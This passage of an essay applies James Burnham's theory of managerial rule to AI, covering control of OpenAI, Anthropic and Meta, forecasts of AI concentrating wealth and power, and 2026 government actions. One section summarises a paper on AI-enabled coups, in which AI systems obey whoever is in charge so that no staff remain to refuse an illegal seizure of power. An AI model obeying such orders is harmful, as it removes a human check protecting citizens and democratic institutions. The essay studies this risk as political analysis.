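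Homoploutia is good evidence that managers and owners are no longer separate groups, but weaker evidence about who rules, because income figures show who gets the favoured share and not who decides how a company is run. The three percent of Americans who qualify number about ten million, and they could include a surgeon with a high salary and a large portfolio of shares who can't dismiss anybody at the companies she partly owns.

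On the American right, Samuel Francis, a columnist who published a study of Burnham in 1984, used Burnham's theory to attack a "managerial elite" of officials, executives and experts who, he argued, ruled at the expense of middle-class Americans. Later writers on the right have made the same charge mainly against civil servants, universities and the media, and they give much less weight to who owns industry.

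### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

An AI company's main instruments of production are its models and the computers that train and run them. Burnham's definition of control suggests asking who can dismiss the company's chief executive, who decides how people may use its models, and who takes the income. The answers differ among OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

In 2023 the power to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive belonged to the board of the non-profit that controlled the business, rather than to investors or managers. The board's duty was to the non-profit's mission, not to the investors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat or vote. It offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770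 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

This partly fits Burnham's theory, because the board had the legal right to decide but could not use it against the people whose work made the company valuable. But most of those people were researchers and engineers, whom Burnham classed as skilled workers, not managers. Many also owned a stake in the company, and Altman's dismissal put at risk an upcoming chance to sell some of it at a valuation of around $86 billion. Their threat to leave was credible largely because Microsoft had the money and the computers to employ them. Altman won with the support of people who had invested in the company or held a stake in it, so the episode is poor evidence that managers can do without owners.

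When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of a new for-profit company. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. But the boards of the foundation and the company had almost the same members, including Altman. Executives decide how customers may use the models, although a safety committee of the foundation can stop a release. The reorganisation also replaced the limits on investors' profits with ordinary shares, and Altman received none. OpenAI therefore looks like a company ruled by its managers, with most of the income going to shareholders. The foundation can still legally overrule the managers, although the last board that tried to do so lasted less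 than a week afterwards.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave the deciding votes to outsiders. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust owns a special class of share that lets it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. The board can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Large investors may have much less say. Court filings made public in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic but had no votes or board seat.

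Amodei and the other executives, not the trustees, run Anthropic. They decide what to build and write the rules for its use. As founders they also own shares, so they profit as owners from their decisions as managers. Anthropic is closer to rule by people who are both, although their power does not come from holding most of the shares. A large enough majority of the stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If the shares in the planned sale to the public carry votes, their buyers could help decide whether the trust keeps its powers.

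Mark Zuckerberg is the founder, chairman and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models. He owns about 13 percent of the company, but most of his shares carry ten votes each. This gave him about 61 percent of the votes in 2025, so other shareholders can't outvote him. The directors can't dismiss him without his consent, because he can replace them. He also sets the policy on who may use Meta's models. In 2024 he argued publicly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released in that form.

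Zuckerberg rules Meta as both an owner and its manager, much as Henry Ford once filled every role in the car company Burnham describes. Meta's other shareholders own most of the company and have a claim to most of its profits, but they cannot remove him.

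## Claims that AI will put power in the hands of a few

Several writers apply Burnham's theory to AI. They agree that AI will change who runs large organisations but disagree about who will gain. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, expects AI to make it common again for owners to manage their own companies, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. Other writers reach similar conclusions without using Burnham, so their arguments don't depend on whether he was right.

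### Writers who cite Burnham

Andreessen co-founded a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He brought up Burnham in an interview on the Latent Space podcast, which a16z reposted in April 2026 as *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*. According to StationLM's notes on the episode, he contrasts the "bourgeois capitalism" of founders such as Henry Ford with the "managerial capitalism" that replaced it. Ford's model did not scale, because a large company needs a layer of managers. Andreessen argues that AI can now do the managers' work and so return control of companies to their founders.

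Burnham would have considered "managerial capitalism" a contradiction, because he thought managers would end capitalism. But Andreessen shares his premise that power comes from coordinating production. If software does that work, the founder no longer has to share power with the managers who used to do it.

The premise leaves out shareholder votes and money. A founder who has sold most of his company does not regain his votes when software replaces his vice-presidents. Zuckerberg, one of Andreessen's examples, controls Meta through his shareholder votes, and he already did when the company needed thousands of managers.

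Founders may also come to depend more on investors. *知名风投a16z：过去75年的“创新方法论”，AI已经彻底改写* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports an argument by Martin Casado, another partner at a16z. Twenty years ago, he says, a start-up of ten people could not have found a use for a billion dollars. Ten years ago, it would have hired so many engineers that they got in each other's way. Now twenty people can spend the money effectively, so capital, rather than engineering, limits what a software company can do. As an investor, Casado has an interest in thinking so, but if he is right, AI strengthens the financiers, whom Burnham considered unnecessary to production.

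Aaron Renn, an American commentator, also expects managers to lose power but is much less cheerful about it. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Dismantle the Managerial Class?* he uses "managers" more broadly than Burnham did, to mean bureaucrats and technocrats in general. He traces their rise to the size of modern organisations. Before about 1835, only a handful of organisations employed more than 100 people. The railways and industrial companies that followed could not run without professional management, so critics of managers had no alternative to offer. Renn thinks AI is the first technology that might let a few people run a very large organisation without a large, independent managerial class.

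Renn's model is Uber, where an algorithm instead of a boss assigns drivers their work. He argues that AI could replace many managers in the same way and put the rest under similar control from the top. A president could then run the federal government without civil servants who resist his agenda. Renn concludes that this may be worse than the managerial rule it would replace, because the most likely bad outcome of AI is that it gives too much power to dictators or an oligarchy. He does not claim that any of this is certain, and he does not want to suppress the technology.

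His evidence is weaker than his argument. He cites tenants in Atlanta who could not find out who their landlord was because they dealt only with contractors and software, and he grants that this did not require AI. His forecast also raises a problem for Burnham. If a president or chief executive can replace the managers whenever suitable software appears, the managers were never the ruling class, and Macdonald was right that they carried out other people's policies. Burnham's best reply would be that managers choose and install the software, and may not install any that replaces them.

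Some investors expect AI to decentralise authority. In *Databricks & the Future of the Firm*, Horowitz and McGuiness (2026) predict that AI agents will let the employees closest to a problem act on it without waiting for information and authority to pass through layers of hierarchy. They add that this is "a big if", since companies would have to change how they record and make decisions. Whoever sets an agent's permissions can also use the same software to centralise authority. For example, an agent that lets a shop assistant approve a refund also lets head office see every refund and set the limit.

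Milanović and Gilman write that AI is about to test the class that managers formed when they became owners, whose members are rich in both wages and income from capital. Having both protects a family, because a salary covers a bad year on the stock market and investments cover a lost job. But their income from capital is fairly modest, at about $20,500 a person in the United States, or a little over $80,000 for a family of four. The top 1 percent by capital income received nearly $100,000 a person in 2022. A family that lost its salaries to AI would still be comfortable, but it would be living on about a fifth of what the top 1 percent receives from capital alone.

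The essay's subtitle is "Artificial intelligence is coming for the meritocracy". The summary above its Italian translation, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), says that for forty years the same people have held the best jobs and received much of the financial income, and that this is coming to an end.

Milanović had been more optimistic about this class in an earlier essay of his own, *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*. The joint essay draws on it, though it does not mention Burnham. In it he imagines a rich country with four classes:

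- people whom AI has made unemployable, living on state payments and cheap entertainment;
- service workers on low or moderate wages, whom AI could displace at any time;
- people rich in both wages and capital;
- "techno-lords" of extraordinary wealth, possibly thousands of them.

He thinks the third class might grow, because its members can use their high incomes to buy shares in the most profitable companies. They can probably buy a good deal of the new capital if their high salaries last another twenty years, but not if AI removes those salaries first.

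Milanović also doubts that the techno-lords would always act as a class. Some might lead the unemployed against the others, as rival leaders did in the last years of the Roman republic. Burnham's managers hold power as a group, so rule by divided techno-lords would differ from theirs even if they were just as few.

### If the powerful no longer needed other people

In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, Milanović (2026) expects the share of national income that goes to capital to rise. That share equals the rate of profit multiplied by the ratio of capital to income. If a country's capital is worth four years of its income and earns 8 percent a year, capital receives 32 percent of income. If companies then build so many data centres that capital grows to six years' income, the share rises to 36 percent even if the rate of profit falls to 6 percent. Milanović says that the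 rate may hold steady or rise, and he does not expect it to fall far enough to cancel the growth in capital.

In the past, when the rich accumulated capital, they often lowered their own returns and pushed up wages. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explains that this happened because capital and labour complement each other. When there are more hammers than hands to use them, hammers lose value and workers' labour gains it. Trammell thinks this is why the economist Thomas Piketty was probably wrong to say that inequality had tended to grow without limit in the past, but is probably right about the future. This limit on inequality lasts only while capital needs workers, because if machines can use the hammers, more hammers need not raise anybody's wages.

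The economist Paul Krugman expects milder effects than Milanović does. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he argues that data centres are drawing investment away from housing and factories, which employ far more people per dollar spent. He expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling wages, but probably not mass unemployment. He also notes that labour's share of income was falling rapidly before the AI boom, so AI can't have caused the whole decline. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that current models differ widely on which occupations and sectors are vulnerable to AI.

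Owners would need political power as well as a larger share of income to become a ruling class, and *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), suggests how they could gain it. Elites have always needed other people's labour, and AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines replaced some kinds of work but created a need for others. Carvalho thinks AI could be different because it automates thinking, spreads across the world at once, applies to almost every industry and matters to national security. He considers the collapse of democratic institutions an unlikely but very serious risk, and says AI could instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

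Burnham argued that managers would rule because production needed them. Carvalho nearly reverses this argument, saying that an elite could rule if production no longer needed anyone else. Burnham's critics replied that slaves were indispensable too, yet did not rule. That objection has less force against Carvalho, whose argument requires only that people who can stop work have some bargaining power. Even slaves could sometimes win concessions by working slowly or running away.

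But people can bargain with more than their labour. Pensioners in democracies produce little, yet governments still raise their pensions because pensioners vote. People who lost their jobs to AI would also keep their votes, unless somebody took them away. Owners would still need customers too. A factory with high fixed costs is profitable only if enough people can afford what it makes, so AI that impoverished the middle class could ruin some of the businesses that had installed it. These points do not rule out Carvalho's risk, but they suggest that the danger lies less in unemployment itself than in what a government could do once it no longer needed the unemployed.

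*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could help a small group seize power. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs many people to carry out his orders, and those people can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. If AI systems replaced enough soldiers and officials, and obeyed whoever was in charge, nobody would be left to refuse. The small group could be political leaders or people who run an AI company.

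Burnham treats staff as a source of power for the managers who direct them, while Davidson and colleagues see staff as a check on the people at the top. Their argument does not require AI to transform the whole economy or the new rulers to have any special skill. It fails if governments keep people in the posts where refusal matters, or require AI systems to refuse illegal orders from anyone. Governments have reasons not to do either, since a rival that automates its army may gain an advantage.

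### Recording what workers know

Soldiers can refuse orders, and skilled workers have a less obvious kind of power, because they know things that head office does not. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) model how AI could weaken this power. They start from Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can't make decisions as well as people on the spot, because so much useful knowledge is local and hard to write down. AI changes this because it can record local knowledge in a form that others can use and can process far more information in one place.

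Suppose a shop manager in a grocery chain decides her own orders and makes a profit of $100 a day, partly because she knows when the school has its sports day and who will want ice cream. If head office decided the orders, it would lose $20 by not knowing such things and gain $10 by moving stock between shops. The shop would make $90, so head office leaves the decision to her.

Suppose AI records enough of what she knows to cut the loss from $20 to $12. Head office would then make $98, still less than she does. Suppose instead that AI lets head office compare every shop every hour, which raises the gain from $10 to $15 but leaves the loss at $20. Head office would make $95. With both changes it would make $103, more than she does, so the decision would move to head office. The manager would also lose her bargaining power, since her knowledge would no longer leave with her if she quit.

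Something like this recording of skill has already happened in customer support. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes a study by Brynjolfsson and others of more than 5,000 support agents. Their AI assistant had learned from millions of past conversations, including those of the firm's best workers. It raised productivity by 15 percent overall, with the largest gains, about 30 percent, among less experienced and less skilled agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as agents with six months' experience who didn't. The firm could now give its best workers' knowledge to anyone it hired. The study is good evidence that AI can record skill, but because it measured output and not authority, it provides little evidence about whether decisions then move to head office.

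Burnham thought that the growing complexity of production had put managers in charge. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, complexity protects managers' power only while nobody else can record or process what they know. The model does not imply that all knowledge will be recorded, since managers who expect AI to copy what they know have less reason to learn or reveal it, and local conditions will keep changing.

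A common claim is that AI developers will rule because only they understand the technology. But Milanović lists programmers first among the workers for whom AI is already a substitute. OpenAI's staff could force Sam Altman's return in 2023 by threatening to leave, because the company could not do without them. If AI does most of their work, such a threat will be much less effective. Developers' skill is therefore a poor basis for lasting power, though those who also own large stakes in their company or control its computers could keep their power after their skill lost its value.

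Many AI company leaders describe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as inevitable. James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that this claim serves the people who build the technology. If it is coming whatever anyone does, the public can decide only whether its own companies build it first. O'Sullivan's objection resembles Orwell's complaint about power worship, and neither shows that the forecast it criticizes is false. The objection is strongest against a company that cites inevitability to avoid regulation. It barely applies to Carvalho, who describes a risk that he wants governments to prevent, or to Milanović, who says that the effects of AI may be impossible to predict.

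### Elections, open models and the state in 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 gave AI companies a chance to turn their wealth into political power. According to *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favoured AI safety did well. The result made strong AI legislation much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it. The industry's spending therefore did not produce the Congress it wanted. But *Transformer* also judged that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, so the industry's candidates may have lost for other reasons. Elections also do not measure private influence over officials, and Burnham expected executive agencies to matter more than legislatures.

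Open-weight models weaken the AI companies' economic position. In November 2026 *The Record* described a report by the Republican chairs of two U.S. House committees, who found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. An American AI company can't keep DoorDash from using a model that a Chinese rival has given away, so it doesn't have full control in Burnham's sense.

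How far this spreads power depends on what remains scarce. Leigh warns that the few owners of the best models could become "toll roads" that the whole economy has to pay to use. By contrast, Manidis and Roberts (2026) argue in *The Commanding Heights* that new models become commodities within months. They point out that Gutenberg went insolvent and that the men who made the great railway fortunes never built a locomotive. They expect lasting wealth to go to whoever controls the scarce things AI needs before it can be useful. On their view, open-weight models may take power away from AI companies without giving it to the public, because a downloaded model still needs computers to run on. Companies that rely on free models also depend on developers continuing to release them and governments continuing to allow them. The committee chairs, for example, want to bar the Chinese models from federal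 contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The American government had already shown that it could stop companies at home. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for voluntary early government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in *Lawfare* described the result as a licensing system in practice.

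For nineteen days, the government, not Anthropic, decided whether anyone could use those models. An AI company that can be stopped so easily is not yet a ruling class. Political connections didn't give the industry much protection either. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had backed Trump's campaign in 2024, partly over AI policy, and by the end of June the technology writer Mike Masnick was mocking them because the president they had supported was "shutting down AI". Yet one short episode can't show that the government would prevail against a company with much more capable models, or one that the government's own army and ministries had come to depend on.

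The department's action does fit Burnham's forecast that executive agencies would take over decisions from legislatures, because the department used existing powers rather than a new law from Congress. But the officials did not gain their power by directing production. They could stop Anthropic's models without knowing how to build one, which again supports Macdonald's view that politicians outrank managers.

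State power over AI companies could also concentrate power. A government that decides which models may be released can protect the public, but it can also favour loyal companies or keep the best systems for itself. Milanović lists nationalising AI companies as one of three possible remedies, alongside a guaranteed income and giving every citizen shares that they may not sell. He notes that nationalisation and citizens' shares could spread the income equally well but differ in who controls the companies. In Burnham's theory, managers would rule through state ownership. Nationalisation would spread power only if voters, courts and legislators could overrule the officials who ran the companies, and Davidson and colleagues' argument suggests that this would become harder as AI replaced the officials' staff.
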